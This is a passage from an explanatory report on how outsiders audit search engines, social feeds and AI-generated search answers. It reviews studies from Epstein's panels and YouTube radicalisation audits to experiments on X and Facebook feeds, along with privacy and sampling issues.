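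Active querying also has an ethical limit, because the plugin's searches end up in the volunteers' search histories. The Australian team couldn't use it to look for vaccine conspiracy theories without signalling to Google that the volunteers were interested in them. Since 2024 the team has instead used simulated computers with invented histories, and has varied the wording of the queries, from "are vaccines harmful?" to "how often should I get vaccinated?" If identical queries return nearly identical results, the larger differences in what people see may come from what they type.

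### What people see when they choose the query

Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) used a passive browser plugin to save the Google results that American volunteers saw in everyday use. Their paper, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, is the preprint of a study that *Nature* published in 2023. They collected 105,327 result pages from 276 people in late 2018 and 227,659 from 459 people in 2020. They also recorded which results the volunteers clicked and which websites they visited overall. Web traffic logs contain only the visits, so they can't show which links a person saw and ignored.

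The team scored each news site by who shared it on Twitter, from −1 if only Democrats did to +1 if only Republicans did. The table shows the difference in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| News sites | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Visited from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited in all browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

For comparison, the Washington Post and the New York Times are 0.026 apart on this scale, and Fox News and the more right-wing Breitbart are 0.134 apart. So Google showed strong partisans on both sides similar sources, but the sources they chose differed more. The small differences in the results were at least partly due to people's ages and search terms. Links to unreliable news sites appeared on about 2% of result pages in 2018 and 0.7% in 2020.

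The study provides some of the best evidence on what a search engine shows real people, but its scores apply to whole websites, so it would have missed Google showing Republicans and Democrats different articles from the same newspaper.

Social networks are harder to record than search results. The Markup, an American investigative newsroom, paid a national panel of Facebook users to run its Citizen Browser, a desktop program that saved what Facebook showed and recommended to them. In January 2021, The Markup reported that Facebook was still recommending political groups, although the company had said it would stop. Testing a promise like that properly requires real accounts, because Facebook bases its group recommendations on users' past activity.

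Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, built RegretsReporter, a plugin that let people flag YouTube videos they wished they hadn't watched. More than 37,000 people installed it, and in its 2021 report Mozilla counted 3,362 flagged videos, 71% of which YouTube had recommended. That figure is a poor measure of how common bad recommendations are. Most volunteers flagged nothing, those who flagged videos used their own idea of what was regrettable, and recommendations account for a large part of all viewing on YouTube anyway. A later version of the plugin recorded recommendations automatically, and in 2022 Mozilla used it to test YouTube's controls for stopping unwanted recommendations. Even the most effective control, "Don't recommend channel", prevented less than half of them.

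Each of these teams had to build its own software and find its own volunteers, which is slow and expensive. *Rally and WebScience* (2022) describes an attempt to share both through a standard toolkit and a pool of participants. Its pilot study on political and Covid news enrolled 2,709 people in four months.

The National Internet Observatory at Northeastern University in Boston is probably the largest academic effort now running. According to the observatory's *For Researchers*, it has collected data from about 10,000 people since November 2022 and has 2,000 to 3,000 active participants. Its plugin saves copies of pages from sites such as Google, YouTube, Amazon and ChatGPT, including Google's AI summaries. Academics anywhere can apply to analyse the data on the university's computers. They can therefore study what Google showed participants before the 2024 US election without having planned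 a study two years ahead.

Market research firms also run panels. *Exposed* (2025) used one from YouGov, which tracks participants through a plugin or a phone app and gives them reward points. Such a panel is useful for studying which websites people visit, but a list of visited sites doesn't include the order of posts in a feed.

### Robert Epstein's election panels

The American psychologist Robert Epstein has drawn much larger conclusions from the same kind of data. Since 2016 his group has installed software on volunteers' computers around US elections. With their permission, it sends search results, search suggestions and recommended videos to the group's servers. The 2016 panel had 95 voters in 24 states, and by 2022 there were 2,742 in ten swing states. *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in December 2023, reports more than 13,000 in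 all 50 states. The project's website, Digital Shield's *"Ephemeral Experiences" Captured*, now puts the panel at "tens of thousands".

Epstein told the senators that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016, and that without monitoring it could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024. To estimate votes from saved web pages, Epstein has to show that the results were slanted and that the slant changed how people voted, and critics have attacked both steps.

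In the 2016 study, online workers rated whether each page of results was biased. In a PolitiFact fact check, *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results* (Kruzel, 2019), Ryan Singel of Stanford Law School objected that the researchers had never defined bias. The researchers had also left out Gmail users because their results looked less biased, and suggested that Google might have recognised these users and sent them neutral results. Singel found this absurd, but an auditor could test it by running the same searches at the same moment from matched browsers with and without a Gmail login.

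It is also hard to decide what unbiased results would look like. On the Twitter scale that Robertson and colleagues use, the average news site in Google's results leans slightly Democratic. They warn that this isn't evidence of left-wing bias, because a score of zero doesn't mean that a site is neutral. Large national newspapers tend to score a little below zero, on the Democratic side, so the results of a search engine that simply favours large newspapers will lean that way too.

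The estimate of votes relies on laboratory experiments that Epstein published in 2015 with Ronald Robertson, who later led the Google study described above. Participants said whom they would vote for, read about the candidates on a mock search engine that ranked one candidate's favourable pages first, and then chose again. Katharina Zweig, one of the researchers behind the German data donation, examined the arithmetic. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects to the measure that Epstein and Robertson called vote manipulation power. In the first experiment, candidate A's supporters rose from 8 to 22 in the group that saw results favouring A. Candidate B's rose from 23 to 24 in the group that saw results favouring B. The measure adds the two gains and divides by the two starting numbers:

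(14 + 1) / (8 + 23) = 48%

But a real search engine can't favour both candidates at once, and the two effects were very different. These participants also barely knew the two Australian politicians they were choosing between. The most realistic experiment took place in India just before an election, with three candidates and 2,150 participants. The favoured candidate gained 29 votes among 709 people in one group, 16 among 688 in another and 32 among 753 in the third, or between 2% and 4% of each group.

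Epstein often says that biased search results can shift 20% of undecided voters, and up to 80% in some groups. According to Zweig, the 20% figure comes from leaving out people who turned away from the favoured candidate, and the 80% figure from testing many subgroups and picking the highest result. Zweig still considers an effect of 2% to 4% important in close elections. It is also unclear how Epstein turned the results of 95 people into 2.6 million votes. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a computer scientist and communication scholar at Northwestern University, told Kruzel that Epstein's paper on the panel, which appeared online in 2017, didn't contain enough information to judge the calculation. Google replied that it had never re-ranked results to manipulate political sentiment.

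Epstein has also been inconsistent about what Google allegedly did. In 2019, when President Trump cited the research, Epstein told The Daily Signal (*4 Things to Know About Trump’s New Voter Fraud Claim*), "I have never claimed that Google deliberately manipulated the 2016 election." But in the 2023 testimony, Epstein said Google shifted the votes "using subliminal techniques".

Despite these problems, a permanent archive of what thousands of voters saw could be very valuable. *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that the UCLA scholar Ramesh Srinivasan called Epstein's larger question extremely important but doubted that Republicans were the victims. A panel of 13,000 also answers the objection that 95 people are too few, but not the objections to how bias is defined and converted into votes.

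### Phones and downloaded files

Most people use TikTok and Instagram in phone apps, which browser plugins can't read. An auditor can send a volunteer's phone traffic through a virtual private network (VPN), which shows which services the phone contacts. But apps normally encrypt what they send and receive, so the auditor can't see the posts. The National Internet Observatory uses VPNs and apps on volunteers' phones. According to its slides, the data include the name of each app, how often the volunteer opened it and for how long, and some content. This collection is hard to keep running because many Android phones shut down background programs to save battery. The Observatory's *Beyond APIs* describes data on what people see on their phones as even rarer than data from social media APIs.

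Screen capture works with any app. A program takes a picture of the screen every few seconds, and other software recognises the text and images. If the program takes a picture every five seconds and a user spends two seconds on each post, it will catch only about 40% of the posts. It will also capture private messages, bank balances and anything else on the screen.

The other option is for volunteers to request and download their own records from the platform, then give them to the researchers. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must normally give people a copy of their data within a month of a request. A separate right to data portability lets people get the data they provided in a machine-readable format. European regulators count records of a person's activity as "provided", but not what the company has inferred from those records. The files cover activity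 on phones as well as computers, and can include activity from before the study began. *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?* (2026) used donated files to examine whether platforms collect less data about users who pay for a subscription.

The files leave a large gap for audits of a ranking because they mostly list what a person did, such as searches, likes and videos watched, and rarely contain everything the platform showed. A recommendation that the user scrolled past is often missing, and so is its position in the feed. TikTok's file lists the videos a user watched and when, but in the form that researchers have worked with, it doesn't show which of them came from the "For You" feed. The platform also produces the file and can change it. Robertson and colleagues used Google's record of users' activity to count clicks in 2018, but by 2020 Google had changed the system so much that they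 had to write their own software for it. Researchers can check whether a file is complete by recording the same person's screen for a few days and comparing the two, but this takes a lot of work for each platform and has to be repeated after every change.

Full files also contain much more than an audit needs, so many researchers let donors filter them before donating. *Me Among Us* (2026) describes such a tool for Google Calendar data. The tool processes the data in the donor's browser, shows the donor charts and the raw entries, and sends nothing unless the donor then decides to donate.

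### Who volunteers, and what weighting can fix

People who install a plugin differ from those who don't. The German project recruited mainly through its partners and Spiegel Online, so it probably reached many people who read the news and were already curious about algorithms. Krafft and colleagues admit that their volunteers may not be representative, but expect that a representative sample would give much the same main result. That seems plausible for identical searches on Google, but it would be a poor assumption for a feed, which depends on each user's interests.

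Researchers can correct for known differences between volunteers and a platform's users by weighting. Suppose that half of the users are under 40, but 80 of an auditor's 100 volunteers are. Political posts make up 10% of the younger volunteers' feeds and 30% of the older ones'. The plain average is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. If the auditor gives each younger volunteer a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each older one a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, the estimate rises to 20%. It also becomes less precise, because 20 people now account for half of the total weight. By a standard approximation, it is about as precise as an estimate from a balanced sample of 64 volunteers.

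The correction works only if the older volunteers are like older users in general. But people who join a study of political content probably care more about politics than most. If the real figure for all users over 40 is 20%, the true average is 15%, so the raw estimate of 14% was nearly right and weighting made it worse. The same doubt applies to Epstein's "politically balanced" panels, since balancing Democrats and Republicans doesn't ensure that either group is typical of its party.

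Paying participants brings in people with less interest in the subject. The National Internet Observatory's *Join Today!* offers $10 for using one of its apps for at least 30 days. A random sample of the population would be better still, but the Observatory calls it expensive in its slides. It proposes comparing its participants with two large academic surveys of Americans and perhaps reweighting the participants. Even a perfect sample would miss some behaviour. The Observatory's plugin, for example, doesn't record private browsing windows, where people presumably do some of the things they don't want recorded.

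### The auditor's own duties

An auditor who designs a plugin decides why and how to process the volunteers' data, so under the GDPR the auditor, or more often their university or organisation, becomes a data controller too. The controller needs a legal basis, usually the volunteers' consent or a public-interest task. It must tell people what it collects, collect no more than it needs, keep the data secure and answer requests for access or deletion. Browsing records can reveal a person's health, religion or political opinions, which the law protects more strictly, so the controller of a large project will usually have to assess the risks in writing before the project starts. The GDPR relaxes some of these rules for research, including limits on how long data may be kept, if the researchers use safeguards such as replacing names with codes.

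Codes don't make the data anonymous. People search for their own names, and the National Internet Observatory can't remove every such clue, according to its *FAQ*. Outside researchers are therefore allowed to take away only combined figures. The Observatory recruits only people living in the United States and keeps their data indefinitely, even after they leave the study. A European project that relied on consent would find this much harder to justify.

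Feeds also raise a consent problem because they contain other people's posts. A volunteer can agree to share her Facebook feed, but that doesn't mean her cousin has agreed to share a post about an operation that appears in it. The GDPR normally requires a controller to inform people whose data it gets from someone else. Researchers can be exempt if this would take disproportionate effort, but they must still protect those people. Platforms can also cite third parties' privacy as an argument against plugins. Bruns recounts that AlgorithmWatch gave up a later plugin project in 2021 after Facebook threatened legal action.

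Collecting less data solves much of the privacy problem. Krafft and colleagues suggested that a Facebook version of their project should have access only to news items and political advertisements in the feed, not to private messages from friends. The plugin could still record that a friend's post appeared fourth, without saving its author or text. The auditor would then know how much of the feed came from friends and how much from news organisations, but not whether Facebook favoured some friends' posts over others.

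## Can outsiders tell the algorithm's effect from the user's own choices?

A plugin can record everything a feed showed someone, but researchers can't tell from that record alone why the feed showed it. Suppose a man watches a few far-right videos, YouTube recommends more, and he clicks on some. After a year, his recommendations are full of far-right videos. The recommender may have led him there, or it may have responded to an interest he would have pursued anyway. Comparing him with other users doesn't settle the question, because people choose what to watch and whom to follow, which researchers call self-selection. Heavy viewers of far-right videos probably differed from other people before they opened YouTube.

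The auditor needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what the same person would have watched without the recommendations. Counting clicks on recommendations can overstate their effect. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of shoppers who come to Amazon for winter gloves, notice a winter hat among the recommendations and click on it. Some of them would have searched for a hat anyway, so the recommendation didn't cause their visit to that page. Earlier estimates that recommenders generate 10% to 30% of a site's activity counted all such clicks, so they were probably too high. YouTube's often-quoted statement that recommendations account for 70% of watch time may overstate their effect for the same reason.

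### The dispute over YouTube's "rabbit hole"

In the late 2010s, critics accused YouTube of leading viewers step by step to more extreme videos. In 2019 the company changed its recommender to show fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and it later reported that people spent far less time watching them through recommendations. Outsiders can no longer test the older version that the critics described.

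The best-known evidence for the accusation is *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019). The researchers sorted 349 channels into four groups: large media outlets; the "Intellectual Dark Web", which included podcasters and academics such as Joe Rogan and Jordan Peterson; the "alt-lite", which entertained white nationalist ideas but denied holding them; and the "alt-right", which openly promoted those ideas. They then followed individual users through 72 million comments. Of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018, about 40% had commented only on the alt-lite or the Intellectual Dark Web in some earlier year. The share who came from the media channels never exceeded 6%.

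Many commenters did move towards the extreme, but their comments don't show how they found the videos. To test the recommender's role, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million recommendations in mid-2019 and simulated a user who clicked on them at random. Starting from an alt-lite channel and following five channel recommendations, the simulated user came across an alt-right channel about 4% of the time. With video recommendations, the figure was about 0.05%. The simulated user had no viewing history, and the researchers warn that personalisation could change the results completely.

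Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, supplied the missing history. They ran 100,000 sock puppets, each of which watched 100 videos of one political slant for 30 seconds apiece. To score a video's slant, they looked at who had tweeted it, and counted how many well-known left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) figures those people followed:

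slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

A score of −1 means very left and +1 very right. After training, each puppet recorded its homepage and then followed the "up next" recommendation for 20 videos.

The homepages matched the histories fairly closely. The first recommendation was very right for 65.5% of the very-right puppets and very left for 58% of the very-left ones. Following the recommendations hardly made the videos more extreme. The average slant of the very-right videos that the very-right puppets watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79. But recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic became more common, rising from 1.2% after the first video to 2.5% after the tenth, and 36% of the puppets received at least one.

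That 36% is less alarming than it sounds, partly because small chances add up over a long trail. A 2% chance at each of 20 steps comes to 33% if the steps are independent. The lists are also broad enough to include the whole Intellectual Dark Web category, so a recommendation of Joe Rogan's podcast would count. The puppets' politics also made less difference than one might expect. Based on the published totals, listed channels accounted for about 1.4% of all recommendations to very-right puppets and 1.0% of those to centrist ones.

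Haroon and colleagues also found a lean to the right. Centrist puppets got a right or very-right video as their first recommendation 44% of the time, and a centrist one only 30%. Yet *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023), which used 360 bots, reached the opposite conclusion the same year. Those bots had their own Google accounts, whereas Haroon's puppets were never logged in, and the two teams measured political slant differently. Either difference might explain the conflict, but the published results don't show which.

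No real person watches 100 videos of a single slant and then accepts every suggestion. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded real viewers. From July to December 2020, 1,181 Americans used a browser plugin that saved the videos they watched and the recommendations beside them. About 15% watched at least one video from an "alternative" channel, roughly what other researchers call anti-woke, and 6% watched one from an extremist channel. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist videos. Many of these viewers had already shown hostility towards women in a 2018 survey.

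Chen and colleagues defined a rabbit hole by four conditions and counted how many video visits met them as they added each one:

1. The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel (0.17% of visits, by 7.3% of participants).
2. The recommendation led from a milder kind of channel to a more extreme one (0.07%, by 5.4%).
3. The person did not subscribe to the new channel (0.02%, by 4.7%).
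4. The person did not subscribe to any other channel of that kind either (0.01%, by 3.0%).

Only 1% of participants reached an extremist channel in this way. About half of all views of alternative and extremist videos began outside YouTube, for instance with a link on another social network. So by late 2020 the popular story of innocent viewers sliding into extremism was true of few people, although 3% of American adults would still be several million.

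The fourth condition also excludes some of the people the critics worried about most. If YouTube recommended an extremist channel to someone in 2017 and the person subscribed, Chen and colleagues count everything that person watched on such channels in 2020 as a free choice. They accept this and call their figures a lower bound.

### Bots that inherit a real person's history

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tried to construct the missing comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023, published in PNAS in 2024). From a Nielsen panel that had tracked the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022, they took 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each. Thirty-two belonged to people who watched almost only centrist news, and 93 to people who watched mostly far-right news. Only about 1% of all histories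 were of the far-right type, so a random sample of 125 would have contained one or two.

For each history, four bots logged in and watched the first 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. The control bot then watched the real person's next 60 videos. The other three each followed a rule instead. One always played the "up next" video, another picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers repeated most of these runs because YouTube's recommendations vary even for identical accounts.

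On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the control watched. For centrists the difference was small, but it grew with the number of far-right videos in the first 60. Ten more far-right videos among those 60 widened the gap by 0.02 to 0.03 points on the partisanship scale, or about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores normally vary). Homepage recommendations were the most moderate.

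In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist watches. Far-right channels practically disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, although a few still appeared on the homepage after 90 videos.

The bots' viewing histories came from real people, but the way they watched was less realistic. They watched each video for half as long as the real person had, and never for more than ten minutes, which compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. The researchers also gave every video from a channel the same political score, so they couldn't tell whether YouTube recommended a channel's milder or harsher videos.

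If 40% of the videos a real user watches in the second phase are partisan, but only 25% are for the bot that inherits the user's history and follows only recommendations, then this user would have watched fewer partisan videos by leaving the choice to YouTube. At that time, the recommender was not pushing this user toward more partisan videos than they already chose.

The recommender may still have affected the 25%. If a new account would get 5%, for example, YouTube is recommending five times as much partisan content to this user as it would to a new one.

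The user might not have watched 40% on a YouTube without recommendations, either. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between control and bot, here 15 points, the user's "preference". But the control replays the history of a real person, who clicked on recommendations as well as searching and following links. If 10 of the 40 points came from recommended videos, and the person would otherwise have watched non-partisan ones, the figure without a recommender would be 30%. YouTube may also have helped to form the person's tastes years before the first phase.

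Much of the dispute comes from the choice of baseline, as the same invented numbers illustrate. Researchers auditing in the style of Haroon and colleagues compare accounts with different histories, so they would compare the 25% with the new account's 5% and report that YouTube gives partisans more of the same. Hosseinmardi and colleagues would compare the 25% with the user's 40% and report that YouTube moderates partisans. Both statements would be true of the same recommender. The rest of the disagreement is probably due to timing, since most of the migration that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues traced took place before the 2019 changes and the other studies came after them. The later evidence suggests fairly strongly that YouTube now recommends extreme videos mainly to people who already look for them. It is still unknown whether the older recommender created some of that audience.

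### Two timelines for the same person

Auditors can compare X's ranked and chronological feeds for real people as well as for sock puppets. If they collect both feeds at the same moment, each user serves as their own control.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's (now X's) ranked timeline with the newest tweets from followed accounts for 806 American users in February 2023. A plugin saved the first ten tweets of each user's ranked timeline while hiding them from the user, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that user followed. The participants then rated the tweets from both timelines, mixed together in random order.

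Tweets in the ranked timeline expressed more anger than those in the chronological timeline (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). People also felt worse about the other side after reading them (0.17). When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, people rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher overall (0.06), but rated the ranked political tweets lower than the chronological political ones (−0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked timeline keeps people on the site for longer. So at least for politics, the algorithm was selecting for what people react to rather than what they say they want.

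Milli and colleagues then reordered the roughly 20 tweets by each user's stated wishes. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking tweets this way may therefore make feeds more one-sided, although a pool of 20 tweets is too small to show much about a real feed.

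A similar pattern appears with people's basic values, such as tradition or caring for others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Ziv Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users with the values they said they held. Users' stated values correlated at 0.30 with the values expressed by the accounts they followed, but at −0.15 on average with the values the algorithm amplified (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans).

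Replies might be the reason. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but they also replied to posts that annoyed them, and X's published code gave replies far more weight than likes. Users who argue with posts they dislike may therefore see more of them. The idea is plausible, but replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions. Epstein and colleagues had value labels for just 961 reactions from 149 people, and they say the idea still needs an experimental test.

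Even when the two timelines clearly differ, the accounts' political labels may not explain why. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Milli's data and found that right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the ranked timeline, for Democratic and Republican users alike. The gain disappeared once they controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Elon Musk, who had bought the company four months earlier, had replied to it or shared its posts. That suggests the algorithm favoured these characteristics rather than conservatism itself. (Ibrahim and colleagues' engagement models for TikTok served the same purpose as these controls.) Whatever the cause, users still saw a timeline that had moved to the right. Musk's attention can't be the whole explanation, because Twitter's own experiment on about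 two million users had found a tilt towards right-leaning politicians and news sources before he bought the company.

### Changing what people see

Comparing two timelines can show what an algorithm adds, but not whether it changes anyone's opinions. To test that, researchers have to assign feeds to users at random and measure their opinions later. Random assignment deals with self-selection because users' earlier choices should be similar on average across the groups.

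Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered people's X feeds with a browser plugin, so they didn't need X's permission. Their experiment, published in Science in 2025, involved 1,256 American users during the 2024 election campaign. The plugin found posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them down for some people and up for others. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder, by around two points on a 100-point scale either way. According to The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, a change of that size usually takes about three years in the United States. The effect is striking for so small an intervention, although the three-year comparison makes it sound larger than two points does. Milli and colleagues add that moving hostile posts down did not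 reduce how often people liked and shared posts, which matters because platforms might lose money if it did.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) describes experiments with a YouTube-like site that the researchers built from real videos and recommendations. After each video, participants chose the next one from four options. For some people, three of the four took the same political side as the last video, and for others the options were evenly split between the two sides. The mix of options had limited effects on political attitudes. But participants chose at most five videos in one sitting, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of years of viewing.

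These experiments test rankings that researchers designed, whereas Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these, 4,965 completed the final survey. About 85% said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

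Because X already let people choose their feed, this was effectively two experiments. About half of the 1,206 participants who had been using the chronological feed had to switch the algorithm on, and about half of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed had to switch it off. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who kept the same feed.

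| Outcome | Switched algorithm on | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6* |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9* |
| Finds the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0* |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8* |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2* |

\* Not statistically significant.

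Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the political attitudes, which is a small effect but not a trivial one for seven weeks. Most of the shift came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed. Switching the algorithm on or off didn't affect which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

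A likely reason is that the two feeds showed different mixes of posts. Several hundred participants ran a plugin that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11.3% and 26.7% respectively. Morosini and colleagues later found a similar tilt using accounts run by AI agents.

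More surprisingly, switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect. The sample for that test was three times as large as the one for switching it on, so an opposite effect of the same size would almost certainly have shown up. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because of whom people follow. Those who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, and their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off still follow those accounts, so they still see much of the same content.

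If that is right, the chronological feed already reflects choices that the algorithm prompted, so a comparison of the two feeds, like Milli's, will tend to understate the algorithm's influence.

The asymmetry may also arise because only the switch was assigned at random. People had chosen their original feed themselves, and those who had actively turned the algorithm off may react to it differently. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match in age, education and similar traits, and the results held. They acknowledge that they couldn't do the same for personality.

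### The 2020 experiments with Meta

Around the 2020 US election, outside academics worked with Meta on a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. The academics helped design the studies and had the final say over the papers, while Meta's employees ran the experiments and handled the raw data. The main feed experiment, which Andrew Guess and colleagues published in Science in 2023, included more than 20,000 consenting users of each platform. A random group of them got a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one for three months.

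The chronological group spent less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Other experiments in the project also changed what people saw, for instance by showing them less content from like-minded sources, and had no measurable effect on attitudes.

The experiment on X gives a reason to doubt the conclusion many readers drew from this, that feed algorithms have little political influence. Meta's participants had also been using an algorithmic feed for years and only switched it off, and on X, too, switching it off had no effect. Gauthier and colleagues note that experiments in which people left Facebook altogether, and so also lost the accounts they followed, did find some political effects. Leaving reduced polarisation in 2018 and seemed to reduce support for Trump in 2020, although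 the second result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. None of this proves that Facebook's algorithm changed anyone's politics, because Facebook is a different platform from X and nobody has published a similar experiment in which Facebook users switched the algorithm on for the first time.

Milli and colleagues point to a further limit, which also applies to the independent experiments. Changing the feeds of a few thousand people leaves everyone else's incentives as they were, so no experiment on individual users can measure how posts would change if a platform switched its algorithm off for everyone. People who write angry posts because such posts spread well might then start to write something else.

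In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues raised a more specific objection in Science. Around the election, Meta had made emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and some were in force during the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues showed that the changes reduced misinformation in the ordinary algorithmic feed, which Guess and colleagues had used for comparison. The chronological group had seen more content from untrustworthy sources than the algorithmic group. The experiment had partly measured a temporary algorithm, but readers could easily conclude from this result that Facebook's normal one protects people from misinformation.

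Guess and colleagues replied that they had already said in their paper that the results might have been different under a different algorithm. That is a fair defence of the experiment, since random assignment still makes the two groups comparable, but a weaker one of how people have used the findings. Bagchi's criticism also applies more to what users saw than to what they came to believe, because it includes no evidence that attitudes would have changed under the usual ranking.

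Researchers who work without the platform's cooperation face this problem too. X could have changed its ranking at any point in the summer of 2023, and Gauthier's team would probably not have noticed, because it saved feeds only at the start and the end.

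## How do you audit a search engine that writes its own answers?

Since 2024, Google has put a few paragraphs of generated text, called an AI Overview, above the links for many searches. Its newer AI Mode answers in a conversation, and many people now ask ChatGPT things they would once have typed into Google. These systems mostly work by searching the web for relevant pages and then having a language model write an answer from them, usually with links to some of the pages.

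An auditor can collect these answers with sock puppets or plugins, like any other search result. The harder part is deciding what to compare.

### What changes when the output is text

Generated answers vary far more than ranked lists. In Hannák's pilot test on Google, two identical browsers had an average Jaccard index of 0.998. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) repeated the same queries on AI search tools and reports an index for the cited websites of about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. Two people whose answers have only 40% of their sources in common may therefore be getting the same treatment. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of generated search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources even when the answers read much the same.

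Some of this variation comes from the language model, which picks its words partly at random, and some comes from the search step. Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, but even at a temperature of zero, the search step can find different pages. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an audit of 4,706 queries by Kirsten and colleagues. In that audit, the pages used for AI Overviews overlapped by 18% over two months, compared with 45% for Google's ordinary results.

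There is also no fixed set of links to rank. An AI Overview may not appear at all, and when it does, many of its sources come from outside the first page of results. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) summarises a study of 11,500 queries by Grossman and colleagues, in which the sources of Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini overlapped little, with an average Jaccard index below 0.2. The citations also don't show everything the system read. The same paper cites Strauss and colleagues, who found a substantial gap between the pages models apparently visited and the pages they cited.

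An auditor has to check each claim separately against the facts and against the linked page. A claim that repeats the page faithfully can still be false, and the page may never mention a claim that is true.

Chatbots also personalise answers in new ways. Earlier messages in a conversation affect later answers, and ChatGPT can carry details from one conversation into another if its memory is switched on. Opening a new chat for each question stops earlier messages in the same conversation from affecting the answer, but the auditor also has to switch memory off or use a fresh account. To test personalisation, an auditor instead leaves memory on and holds different conversations on different accounts.

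### A workable procedure

Published audits differ in their details, but together they suggest something like this:

1. Choose the questions before collecting any answers, ideally from real searches, and write a few rewordings of each. According to Grossman and colleagues, small changes in wording alter the sources of AI Overviews more than those of ordinary search.
2. Write down what a good answer to each question must include and which errors would be serious.
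3. Ask every question many times, in a new chat with memory off. Test the products or user groups at the same time.
4. Save the full answer, the date, the location, the model version and a copy of every cited page. Record refusals too.
5. Split each answer into single claims. Score whether each claim is true, whether the cited page supports it, and what the answer as a whole leaves out.
6. Hide from the graders which product or user group an answer came from. If a language model does the grading, have people grade a random sample without seeing its verdicts.
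7. Repeat the audit when the company changes the model.

Omissions are easy to overlook because every sentence in an incomplete answer can be true. "You need photo ID to vote" is correct for a UK general election, but it would mislead someone in Edinburgh voting in a Scottish Parliament election, which doesn't require it.

An AI grader may also make more mistakes in one direction than the other. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used a classifier called HallOumi to decide whether cited pages supported the statements in AI Overviews. HallOumi agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the coders found support and HallOumi didn't, so it counted 13 fewer supported statements than they did. The researchers corrected their overall estimate for this difference. Such a correction fixes the average, but it wouldn't help if the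 grader were harsher on one group's answers than on another's. Detecting that requires people to check enough answers from each group.

### How many repeats are enough?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot makes more mistakes about voting rules when its memory records the user as a new citizen. The auditor asks a question eight times from each kind of account and gets two wrong answers for ordinary users and four for new citizens. That is twice as many, but a gap of two or more would turn up in about 44% of such tests even if the chatbot treated both groups alike and was wrong 37.5% of the time.

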